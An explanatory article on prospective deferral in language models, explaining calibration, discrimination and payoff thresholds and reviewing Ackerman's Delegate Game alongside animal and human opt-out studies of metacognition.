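# Whether language models choose to answer or defer before giving a response

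## What it means to decide before answering

A large language model will answer almost any question, including many that it gets wrong. Some experiments also let the model defer, which means declining to answer the question on its own. It can abstain, so that nobody answers, ask for help, or delegate the question to a named other party, such as a teammate or an expert. A prospective decision is a choice between answering and deferring that the model makes before it writes an answer. Researchers use these decisions to test whether a model can detect that it is likely to be wrong, and act on that, without relying on the model's description of its own knowledge.

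In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) asked models, among other questions, when a patch added sawmills to the video game Terraria. Suppose the model may reply with a date or with the word "pass", and that a right date earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a pass scores nothing. A model that can recall the date should give it, but one that only loosely associates the game with the year 2011 will do better, on average, to pass. Over several hundred such questions, an experimenter can check whether the model passes on the ones it would have missed. The experimenter identifies those with a baseline test, a separate run in which the model must answer every question.

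Asking a model "how sure are you?" looks like a simpler test, but the answers are hard to interpret because models learn from a vast body of human writing in which people often state how sure they are. A reply of "90%" may reflect whatever internal state makes the model likely to be right, or it may just be the kind of reply that usually follows such a question. Ackerman had models rate their confidence in eight bands, from under 5% to over 90%, and compared the ratings with their choices in a game where they could hand questions to a teammate. The ratings mostly followed surface cues, such as a question's topic or length, that suggest difficulty to anyone, and did so more closely than the choices did. In most cases, the choices more closely followed how uncertain the models had been on the baseline test.

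So the choice helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because models' choices also followed surface cues, though less strongly. A single deferral shows only that the model's confidence was below its threshold for answering. A stated confidence of 62% would be more informative, if it were reliable.

### Monitoring, control and confidence

Psychologists class this ability as metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognitive states and using what one learns to control behaviour. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) described monitoring and control in a way that researchers on animals and on language models have since borrowed. They divide a mind into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of the object level. In monitoring, information passes from the object level up to the meta-level. In control, the meta-level changes what the object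 level does. They compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

Suppose a model gets nine in ten geography questions right but only three in ten chemistry questions. The model is monitoring if its internal state reflects this difference. It is exercising control if it then answers the geography questions and defers on the chemistry questions. Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. A model might register the difference and still answer every question, or it might defer on every tenth question however likely it is to be right.

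People are imperfect at judging what they know and acting on that judgment. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. The students later recalled 49% of the items. They may have misjudged how well they had learned the items, or they may have judged well enough but stopped studying early anyway. We can't tell which from the score alone, and the same ambiguity arises whenever a model defers too rarely.

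Research on language models uses the word "metacognition" more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature and finds no agreed definition; many papers use the word for any model that rereads and revises its output. Deferral requires metacognition in the older, stricter sense.

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct. The model can state it, or a researcher can infer it, usually from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If it assigns 0.70 to the letter B and 0.10 to each of A, C and D on a four-option question, a researcher may take 0.70 as its confidence in B. Some companies do not release these probabilities, but a researcher can instead ask the same question many times, as Ackerman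 did with several models. Seven Bs in ten tries would again suggest a confidence of about 0.7. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that studies consistently find inferred confidence better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Entropy summarizes the whole spread of probabilities in one number. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the options, where p is each option's probability, and it is measured in bits. The spread above (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) has an entropy of about 1.36 bits. Four equal probabilities give 2 bits, the maximum for four options, while 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others gives only 0.24. Entropy can also differ between spreads with the same top probability. A model that splits evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that puts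 0.5 on one option and divides the rest evenly among the other three has 1.79.

These are a researcher's measurements. The model does not use them as it writes, because the network's last layer produces the probabilities too late to inform the choice of the token they belong to. However, Ackerman thinks it plausible that the model has access to an earlier signal that rises and falls with them.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if 50 are right, it is overconfident. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a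 randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would score 1. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a set of multiple-choice questions. The model was also overconfident on those questions, which shows that a model can discriminate fairly well and still be poorly calibrated.

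For deferral, discrimination matters more than calibration. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5, but its confidence gives no reason to defer on one question rather than another. A model that reports 95% whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong has very poor calibration, but deferring whenever its confidence is below 92% would prevent every error.

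### Where the choice falls

Experiments on deferral put the choice at different points, and the same pattern of choices can mean different things depending on the point.

In the cleanest design, the model first sees the question and writes a single token, meaning "answer" or "defer". The experimenter shows the question again and collects a reply only if the model chooses to answer. Ackerman ran a version of this as a control. The decision is plainly prospective because the model has not yet written an answer to inspect, and no answer competes with the option to defer. But the model processes the whole question before it writes the decision token, and that processing may already favour one reply.

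Many experiments save a step by having the model answer or defer with a single token. On a multiple-choice question, it writes A, B, C or D, or a fifth letter to pass the question on. Because the probabilities of all the tokens must sum to one, deferral becomes more likely when the answers become less likely, so a model can appear to defer sensibly without monitoring whether it knows the answer. Suppose the deferral letter always has a raw weight of 1. On a question the model knows, B might have a weight of 9 and the other options 0.1 each, so the model writes B. On a question it doesn't know, the four options might have 0.8 each. A model that always writes the most likely token will then defer, because every answer's weight is now below the unchanged weight of the deferral letter.

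Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, uses the term "response competition" for the equivalent in animals, where an animal with no strong urge towards any answer is more likely to default to the opt-out. In Ackerman's decision-only control, which addresses this worry, models that had deferred selectively in the main game generally still did so, but more weakly. The effect may have weakened because competition had produced part of it, or because the two-step format confused the models, as Ackerman suspects it might have. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

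In a third design, the model judges a draft it has already written, which is called a retrospective judgement. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, used this design for five of six tasks. The model had to answer, then say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on it. The draft is useful evidence, but any reader of it would have the same evidence. A model might withdraw an answer because it reads badly, and that judgement needs no access to the process that produced the answer. According to Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, judgements before and after a test seem to rely on different mechanisms in people and other animals.

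In Cacioli's sixth task, models had to choose beforehand whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Across 20 models, the rate of answering directly had a correlation of only 0.17 with how selectively models withdrew wrong answers after giving them. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself, and Cacioli relies more on individual cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones, but when it had to choose beforehand, it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation. Whether that interpretation is fair depends on the payoffs, discussed below.

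Hidden reasoning makes it harder to tell when a model decided. A reasoning model writes out its working before its visible reply, and the user may see none of that working. The reply can therefore begin with the decision even if the model has already solved the problem. The model may solve it first even when asked only about its confidence. When Ackerman ran models in their thinking mode, their token probabilities showed very little uncertainty by the time of the final reply, which fits their having already settled on an answer. A decision made at that point may still be a good one, but it can't show that the model judged its chances before trying.

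### Opt-out tests in animals and people

Comparative psychologists used this design before language models existed. Animals cannot report how sure they are, so the researchers let them skip difficult trials and observed when they did. J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such report in 1995, on a bottlenosed dolphin. As Hampton recounts it, the dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for lower tones, which went down to 1,200 hertz. Its accuracy fell as the low tones approached 2,100 hertz. The experimenters then added a third paddle that replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin used it mostly for tones near 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes.

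The dolphin seems to have known when it was unsure. The main objection is that it could have learned to press the third paddle for tones near 2,100 hertz because those tones had brought it few rewards in the past, just as it had learned to press the other paddles for other tones. Pitch and difficulty went together in every trial, so the data can't distinguish a feeling of uncertainty from a habit attached to certain sounds.

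Hampton generalises the point by distinguishing private from public mechanisms. If someone asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, and nobody else can do it for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes based on your qualifications, and the friend could have predicted that answer. Both judgements may be correct, but only the first uses information that an outside observer lacks.

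In an experiment with rhesus monkeys published in 2001, Hampton tried to rule out the public routes. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could take a test that required it to pick that picture out from others. Before the test pictures appeared, it could accept the test, with a favoured reward for a correct response, or decline it for a less attractive reward that was certain. On some trials it had to take the test. These forced trials serve the same purpose as a language model's baseline test, since they show how well the monkey does when it cannot be selective. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on the tests they had to take, as one would expect if they declined when their memory was poor.

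Two variations strengthened the case. On some trials the experimenter showed no picture, leaving nothing to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays, which weaken memory. The main reply to the learned-cue objection is that the pictures were new every day, so a monkey couldn't have a history of failure with a picture it hadn't seen before. Because the monkeys chose before the test appeared, their choice could not depend on hesitation between the options or on competition between answering and opting out.

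Putting the choice before the test is not enough by itself, and Hampton criticizes other studies that did so. In Suda-King's experiment with apes, the test objects were visible while the animals decided, so Hampton doubts that the judgement was truly prospective. Foote and Crystal separated the choice from the test in a study of rats, but never checked whether the behaviour carried over to new stimuli. Hampton left open a small possibility that even his own monkeys sensed from their posture or arousal whether they had been paying attention, and decided on that basis. In 2009 he tentatively called introspection the most likely explanation of the result. Hampton (2019) later wrote that some animal metacognition does appear to rest on introspection of private states.

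Other laboratories addressed the learned-cue objection by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials, so that the animal could not link a reward to a particular stimulus. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the primate results, and that great apes and some macaques do monitor and control some of their own cognition. The question is still open for capuchin monkeys. There is also a philosophical objection that an animal may be uncertain, and react to its uncertainty, without knowing that it is uncertain. No rearrangement of trials seems able to remove this objection, but it matters less for deferral, because a state that reliably steers the animal away from its errors is useful whether or not the animal knows it is in that state.

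The learned-cue objection is harder to answer for language models than for monkeys. An experimenter can show a monkey a new picture that it hasn't learned to associate with difficulty, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about which subjects people find hard, and it can apply what it learned to a new question.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on two-digit sums and products such as 23 × 27, repeating some problems until people began to remember the answers. Each time a problem appeared, they first had to say whether they would recall the answer or calculate it. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) reports that people had 850 milliseconds to decide, too little time to retrieve the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin a recalled answer or 20 seconds to calculate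 one. The payoffs strongly favoured correct recall, because otherwise calculating every time would have been the safe choice.

When people opted to recall an answer, they usually could, and when they opted to calculate, they usually could not have recalled it. Nelson and Narens compare such rapid judgements to a contestant on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* signalling before having the answer. Yet the judgement did not depend on the answer. When Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts, exposure to the parts predicted the feeling of knowing better than knowledge of the answer did. They also switched the operator in familiar problems, so that a practised multiplication became an addition. People did not know the answers to these altered problems but were just as likely to think that they did.

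Schunn and colleagues tested whether people might still have glimpsed a wrong answer left over from the original problem. They showed some problems often but usually took them off the screen as soon as the person had chosen between recall and calculation, so the problems grew familiar while their answers got little practice. If a glimpsed answer drove the choice, people should have kept choosing to calculate. Instead, they chose recall more often as the problems became more familiar, and a further experiment found the same effect even when the familiarity came from the day before.

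A decision can come before any answer and be right most of the time, yet still be based on how familiar the question looks. This strategy works as long as the questions that look familiar are also the ones a person can answer, but it fails when someone changes the operator in a familiar arithmetic problem. Knowing when the decision was made rules out some explanations of a good deferral, but we need further tests to find out what the decision is based on.

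### When answering is worth more than deferring

To say whether a model defers sensibly, one needs a standard. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Call the score for a right answer R, the score for a wrong one W, and the expected score for deferring D. Answering has an expected score of

p × R + (1 − p) × W

and the model should answer when this exceeds D. Rearranged, with R greater than W, the rule is to answer when

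p > (D − W) / (R − W).

The right-hand side is the best threshold. It depends on the payoffs and on what happens to a deferred question, but not on the model's own ability.

Suppose first that a teammate is right 60% of the time, and that the team scores a point for each right answer, whoever gives it, and loses nothing for a wrong one. Then R is 1, W is 0 and D is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6. A model with a 55% chance of getting a question right should delegate it, even though it would probably have been right. The gain from choosing well can be large. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50. It can expect 60 right answers whether it answers all of them or delegates all of them. If it answers the 50 it is good at and delegates the rest, it can expect 45 plus 30, or 75. A model with the same overall accuracy but no discrimination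 could expect only 60. The calculation assumes that the teammate is equally good at everything. If the teammate is strong in chemistry and weak in history, the threshold should be higher in chemistry.

In the game with the sawmill question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a pass earns 0. The threshold is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 0.5. At 60% confidence an answer is worth 0.2 points on average, and at 40% it is worth −0.2.

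Outside games, it is often easier to think in losses. Suppose a support system can escalate a query to a person, which uses one unit of staff time, while a wrong answer loses the equivalent of four units and a right answer loses nothing. Then R is 0, W is −4 and D is −1, so the threshold is 3/4, and the system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, if an error is k times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/k, so it is 90% for an error ten times as bad. This assumes that the person resolves the query and that a right answer brings no bonus. If a right answer in the example were worth one unit, the threshold would fall from 75% to 60%.

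In Cacioli's task, a right answer earned full credit if given directly and half credit if given after a hint, while declining earned a quarter. Declining is therefore better than answering directly only when the model's chance of being right is below 0.25, and asking for a hint can be better only when that chance is below 0.5, even if the hint guarantees a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time and averaged 0.91, so it must have been right about nine times in ten. If it had foreseen every error and asked for a hint each time, its average would have risen by at most about 0.05. Answering directly so often was close to the best strategy under these payoffs, so it is weak evidence that the model cannot regulate itself.

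A departure from the right threshold is also ambiguous, because the fault could lie in monitoring or in control. Suppose the support system, where the right threshold is 0.75, has faulty monitoring and is overconfident by 0.2, so that it registers 0.75 when its true chance of being correct is 0.55. It will answer queries it should escalate. A perfectly calibrated system with faulty control, which treated an error as only a little over twice as bad as an escalation, would answer exactly the same queries. Steyvers and Peters make a related observation that people's apparent overconfidence can be the best policy given their rewards. To tell the two systems apart, an experimenter must either measure confidence independently of the choice, for example with token probabilities from a baseline test, or change the payoffs and see whether the choices change.

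## The Delegate Game: answer the question or hand it to a teammate

The sawmill question comes from a set of experiments that Ackerman released in September 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the main experiment, the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team of two. It can answer each question itself or delegate it to its teammate. Seventeen models from seven companies played, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and some much weaker ones.

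### How the game works

Each model first takes a baseline test with questions from two public collections. GPQA has four-option, graduate-level science questions, most of which take some reasoning. SimpleQA has short factual questions with no options. Because the collections differ in both the kind of knowledge they need and the form of the answer, Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. He could then tell whether a model had trouble with facts or just with questions that offered no options. A panel of language models marked the short answers.

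The game opens by showing the model a record of a first phase, which lists 50 questions and whether its teammate got each one right. The record doesn't include the model's own results. The teammate is fictitious, so the experimenter can choose how strong or weak its record is. The model then gets a new question from the same collection. If the question is multiple-choice, the model replies with A, B, C or D to answer, or with T to delegate.

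The model can use the teammate's record to set its threshold for delegating. Under the expected-score rule, it should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. The record is also meant to discourage the model from delegating a question just because people tend to find it hard. It describes a particular teammate who gets some questions right and others wrong, which gives the model a reason to consider who is answering as well as how hard the question looks.

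### What good delegation is worth

Suppose a model would get 6 of 10 questions right and its teammate has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The team's score depends on which questions the model delegates.

| What the model does | Its own right answers | Teammate's expected right answers | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Delegates all ten | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Delegates four at random | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6 |
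| Delegates four, two of which it would have missed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Delegates four, three of which it would have missed | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Delegates exactly the four it would have missed | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Delegating at random is worse than never delegating, because the teammate is the weaker player. The model needs some skill at choosing which questions to delegate just to match the score of 6 it would expect without delegating. If it would have missed two of the four questions it delegates, it gains one expected point on those two and loses one on the other two, which leaves its expected score at 6.

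That break-even case also shows why a model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer overstates the benefit of delegating. The model gets four of the six questions it answers right, or 67%, up from 60% on all ten. It has picked out its errors better than chance, but the team has gained nothing.

### Two measures of self-knowledge

The team's score depends on the model's self-knowledge, but also on other things, such as how good the teammate is and how willing the model is to delegate. So Ackerman also measured the correlation between each model's choices and its baseline results. The correlation is 1 if the model answers exactly the questions it got right in the baseline test, and 0 if its choices are unrelated to those results. In the table, the correlation is 0.17 for the break-even case and 0.58 for the case with three errors among the four delegated questions.

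A raw correlation would give the model credit for following surface cues. If obscure questions look obscure, and the model also tends to miss them, then delegating whatever looks obscure will produce a positive correlation without any self-knowledge. A partial correlation corrects for this. With a single cue, such as how easy a question looks, the formula is

(r_ac − r_ae × r_ce) / √[(1 − r_ae²)(1 − r_ce²)]

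where r_ac is the correlation between answering and having been correct at baseline, r_ae is the correlation between answering and looking easy, and r_ce is the correlation between being correct and looking easy. Suppose r_ac is 0.30. If r_ae is 0.6 and r_ce is 0.5, their product is also 0.30 and the partial correlation is zero, so the question's appearance accounts for the whole relationship. If they are 0.4 and 0.3, the partial correlation is about 0.21, and something besides appearance links the choice to the result.

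The experiment controlled for several cues at once. Some were descriptions that came with the questions, such as the topic or type of answer. Another was difficulty, estimated by asking the model what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer.

This correction removes only the measured cues, so a model could still be using others. It may also remove some real self-knowledge, because the difficulty estimate comes from the model under test. If a model guesses that few people know something partly because it doesn't know it either, controlling for the estimate removes part of the signal that the experiment is meant to detect.

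The second measure replaces baseline correctness with baseline entropy. Correctness is a rough guide to how uncertain the model was, because a model can guess right or be confidently wrong. Entropy is closer to what a self-monitoring model would need. This measure tests whether a model delegates on the questions where its probabilities were most spread out, whether or not its baseline answer was right. Ackerman could compute it only for models whose companies release token probabilities, and only on multiple-choice questions, since entropy is hard to define over short answers that a model can word in many ways.

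### What the models did

Many of the models showed a little self-knowledge in choosing when to delegate. After the correction for surface cues, the highest partial correlation between delegation and baseline correctness was 0.3 across all 17 models and four question sets. The highest with baseline entropy was nearly 0.5, and most of the models that could be tested showed a significant relationship between delegation and entropy on both multiple-choice sets.

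Few models showed evidence of self-knowledge on all four sets. More capable and more recent models generally did better, a trend that was statistically significant on three sets and narrowly missed significance on the fourth, the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Newer models also tend to be larger and to have had different post-training, so the trend doesn't show which of these differences helped.

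The models were no better at telling whether they knew a fact than whether they could work out a hard science problem, although people might expect to find the first easier. Earlier results even suggested that the models were better at judging the science problems. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, eight of 11 models had higher accuracy on the GPQA questions they chose to answer than on the whole set, while only two did on SimpleQA.

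Swapping the formats showed that question format accounted for much of that gap. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given answer options, and models did worse on the science questions without them. But the correlation between choosing to answer and baseline correctness, which is less sensitive to how often a model delegates, differed less between the two question sets. The format seems to have changed the models' willingness to answer more than their ability to tell what they knew.

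The models also lost points on SimpleQA for different reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered too often, while Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often. A DeepSeek model too often gave wrong answers during the game to questions it had answered correctly at baseline. xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same and also delegated too often.

Almost every model failed the strictest test, which is whether the team scored higher than the better of its two members. The model could match the better member's score by always answering or always delegating, so only a higher score shows that the team gained from the model's self-knowledge. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, and only on GPQA (by 5.4 percentage points) and SimpleQA (by 8.6). In the large majority of other cases, the team scored well below its better member, so the model would have done better by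 following one of those fixed rules.

### Why the scores are low

The measure partly explains this. For a model to delegate the questions it would get wrong, an internal signal must distinguish them from the ones it would get right, and the available evidence suggests that this signal is often poor. When Ackerman used baseline token probabilities to separate right answers from wrong ones, the AUROC was between 0.5 and 0.75.

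Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and delegates half, and its confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.75, the top of that range, it could at best answer about 68% of the questions it would get right and 32% of those it would get wrong. The correlation between answering and being right would then be 0.37. With an AUROC of 0.6, the limit would be about 0.14. A partial correlation of 0.3 looks less weak beside these limits, although the model may have a better internal signal than its token probabilities show.

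The entropy measure avoids this problem because it measures only whether the model used the signal it had. Ackerman compares the best correlation, just under 0.5, with a possible 1. That is a little harsh, since a binary choice can't correlate perfectly with a continuous quantity. If entropy followed a bell curve and the model delegated exactly the more uncertain half of the questions, the correlation would be about 0.8. Even the best model fell well short of that. The paper offers three explanations, more than one of which may be true.

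**Reluctance to delegate.** Nearly all the models delegated more often to a stronger teammate, so they had learned something from the first phase. But some were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and GPT-5 was the most reluctant. Across two question sets and two formats, four OpenAI models showed a significant bias towards answering in all but one case.

To measure this bias, Ackerman multiplied the rate at which a model answered questions it had missed at baseline by the teammate's accuracy. He then subtracted the rate at which it delegated questions it had got right, multiplied by the teammate's error rate. A positive score means the model answers too often. If the two rates are 20% and 10% and the teammate is right 80% of the time, the score is 0.20 × 0.8 − 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.14. If the teammate is right only 20% of the time, the same choices score −0.04,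 because delegating a question the model can answer is a worse mistake when the teammate will probably get it wrong.

A model with a sensible threshold could also get a high score here if its internal signal were poor. A second measure deals with this by comparing the model's top token probability on each question with the teammate's accuracy. It penalizes the model only for answering when its probability is lower than the teammate's accuracy, or for delegating when its probability is higher.

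A strong bias limits the correlation even if the model knows itself well. For example, a model might get 50 of 100 questions right and delegate only five, all of which it would have missed. Its correlation with baseline correctness would be only 0.23, because it would also answer 45 questions that it gets wrong. GPT-5's weak result could therefore reflect its bias more than its self-knowledge.

The bias differed between models. In the interim report, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too much, so even two Google models erred in opposite directions. The same general pattern appeared when the models had no teammate and could only pass instead of answering, so misjudging the teammate is unlikely to explain it. Ackerman suspects post-training is the cause, at least for OpenAI's models.

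On the questions that models chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, even though the baseline test is meant to show what they would answer in the game. Weaker models were less consistent. The game's prompt contained no new information about the answers, so apparently the different wording and the long record of the first phase were enough to change them.

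A model may answer a question in the game because it is now fairly sure of the right option, but still be marked as overconfident because it chose a wrong one at baseline. When Ackerman removed the questions with changed answers, the advantage of the newer models shrank but did not disappear. The same check is impossible for delegated questions, because the model never answered them in the game.

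A model might have a usable internal signal but fail to connect it to its choice to answer or delegate. The paper's example is Claude Opus 4.1, which did worse than its general ability would suggest. When the prompt did not require a single-letter response, the model often explained its decisions. It tracked the teammate's record reasonably well but sometimes invented its own. On one question it credited itself with 11 right answers out of 50 and delegated, while on others it credited itself with 32 out of 50 and answered.

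These explanations don't seem to come from a model consulting a steady sense of its own confidence. However, the game is designed on the premise that one shouldn't trust what models say about themselves, and that applies to bad explanations as well as good ones. In the single-letter game, Opus 4.1 had no room to write such explanations. Its internal signal might simply have been poor, as Ackerman also acknowledges.

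On some questions, Grok 3 delegated while writing that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 right, then added the answer it would have given itself. Those answers often matched its baseline answers, especially where its baseline probability had been high. So the model sometimes delegated even when it could produce an answer to which it had given a high probability at baseline.

### Whether the choices show self-knowledge

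A significant partial correlation supports self-knowledge only if the controls account for other explanations, such as surface cues, which clearly had a strong influence on the models. These cues were often related to the choice at least as strongly as baseline correctness or entropy was. Some were also misleading, because nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better baseline performance. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

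*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an earlier interim report, describes a similar habit in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to delegate questions whose answer was a person even though its baseline score on them was about average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an outside observer, then saw the same record of the first phase and guessed which new questions Claude would get right. Its guesses helped predict when Claude would delegate, even though Gemini had no access to Claude's internal state.

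Yet Claude's baseline results still predicted its choices after controlling for Gemini's guesses and the other cues. In Hampton's distinction between public and private knowledge, this suggests private knowledge, since the model's choices reflected something that an informed observer had missed. Grok 3's corresponding effect on the factual questions did not quite survive the controls, but most of the effects on GPQA did. Among the successful models, the odds of delegating were between 2.25 and 5.12 times as high for questions they had missed at baseline as for those they had got right, although the intervals around these estimates were wide.

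A reader of that report objected in the forum discussion that the models might just be delegating the hard questions, without clearly modeling themselves or the teammate. The author replied that the game included a teammate because of this concern, and that the model's own baseline results predicted delegation on GPQA better than human difficulty ratings did. This is a reasonable reply if "hard" means hard for people, but a question can be hard for language models in general without being hard for people. Ruling out that explanation requires a comparison with other models, since much of a model's apparent confidence may be common to all of them.

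Ackerman tested whether the teammate helped by removing it. Results in this version, the Pass Game, were broadly similar. But the choice to pass was significantly more strongly related to the model's estimate of how many people would know the answer, with an AUROC 0.07 higher than in the Delegate Game. The choice to delegate was slightly more strongly related to baseline entropy, by 0.036, though this difference narrowly missed significance. So the teammate seems to make models rely somewhat less on apparent difficulty, but they still rely on it.

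The same forum reader worried about putting T among the answer letters and suggested asking the model whether to delegate before letting it answer. The author had considered this but not tried it, because he wanted the model to think about what it might answer instead of judging the question at a glance. The final paper includes such a test, the decision-only control described earlier. The relationship between the choice and baseline entropy was weaker in that test but generally persisted.

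That result makes it unlikely that competition between answer letters explains everything. Selection is another reason for the shrinkage, besides competition and confusion about the format. Ackerman ran this control on models that had already shown self-knowledge in the main game. If some of them had done well partly by luck, their results would probably be weaker the second time, whatever the format. Including the models that had failed would give a fairer estimate. In a separate check, some models played the main game again with a different set of questions, and the pattern was much the same.

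In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a more demanding standard, though they did not test the Delegate Game. They hold that any behavioural test of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the model couldn't succeed using only cues in the input. The second is that the model must represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess", and not merely be influenced by them.

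To show how easily a test can fail the first condition, they re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. The models' success had looked like introspection, but simple classifiers given only the unprocessed input predicted the labels just as well. In a related version of the task, the researchers scrambled the labels before using them to define the activity pattern that the model had to predict. This removed the link to the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

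Ackerman's partial correlations address the same problem, but they control for only a short list of features and a difficulty rating. A classifier that reads the whole question could pick up cues missing from that list. If one trained such a classifier to predict a model's baseline errors, and adding the model's choices still improved the predictions, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

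No pattern of choices in the Delegate Game could meet the second condition by itself. A model may delegate because it represents its own uncertainty, or because the uncertainty directly makes the delegation token more likely, and its choices would look the same either way. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints a warning whenever an internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be perfectly reliable without monitoring anything in their sense. As with the animals, this matters less for deferral than for claims about self-awareness. Ackerman also leaves open that a model may have learned in post-training which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. It could then delegate well by recalling this general fact about itself, without sensing anything about the question at hand.

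### Knowing what one would say

A model might be able to judge that it will probably get a question right without having any access to the answer it will give, just as people are often right that they know a name they can't yet recall. Ackerman devised the Second Chance Game to test whether models have that access. The model sees a question from the baseline test, but not the answer it gave. It is told that its answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating the first answer, it has to work out what it would have said.

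Models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, so each model also played a neutral version, in which it was told that a transmission had been lost and asked to choose again. The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers from the neutral version to the real one, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the real one, the increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, for a score of about 0.38.

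Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and newer and larger models were generally better at this. Even the best changed only about half as often as they should have. All the models changed their multiple-choice answers much less than 75% of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the four letters at random.

A higher rate of change doesn't prove that a model anticipated its answer. It might have guessed at random, chosen an option it thought implausible or made its choice noisier in some other way. Random guessing is unlikely, because nearly all the models were right more often than chance on questions they had previously missed. To test the other two explanations, Ackerman checked whether models tended to switch to their second most likely baseline answer and whether their entropy rose during the game. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed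 every check on both multiple-choice sets.

OpenAI's models delegated less readily than the others, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o in the interim results of the Delegate Game. When Grok 3 delegated a short-answer question, it could often report what it would have answered, but it failed to change its answers to those questions in the Second Chance Game. So a model's skill at one of these tasks is a poor predictor of its skill at the other.

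Models were more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about, which counts against a simple self-simulation explanation. A model that can foresee its answer should find it easiest to avoid when that answer is nearly certain. We would also expect this result if the prompt merely unsettled the models, since a small disturbance is more likely to change an uncertain answer.

### A related test on later models

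The Delegate Game tested models from 2025 and earlier, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones. The nearest follow-up, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), uses a different game. It tested 28 models on short stories in which characters, including the model, put objects in containers and walk in and out of a room. At the end of each story, the model is told who will have to name the contents of a container. It can then ask another character for information, tell someone something or pass. Asking and telling each carry a half-point penalty, and a right answer earns the answerer's team one point.

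In the self-knowledge task, the model is the player who must answer. If it was in the room when the last object went into the container, it has the information it needs and should pass. If it left while others stayed behind, its information may be out of date, and it should ask its teammate. The two cases were equally common, so a model that always asked or always passed would score 50%.

When models had to act without writing out any reasoning first, none did notably better than that, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones. The most recent of them were better at judging other people's knowledge, and matched the human players at working out when a teammate needed to be told something. When they could reason in writing, several recent models also reached human level on the self-knowledge task.

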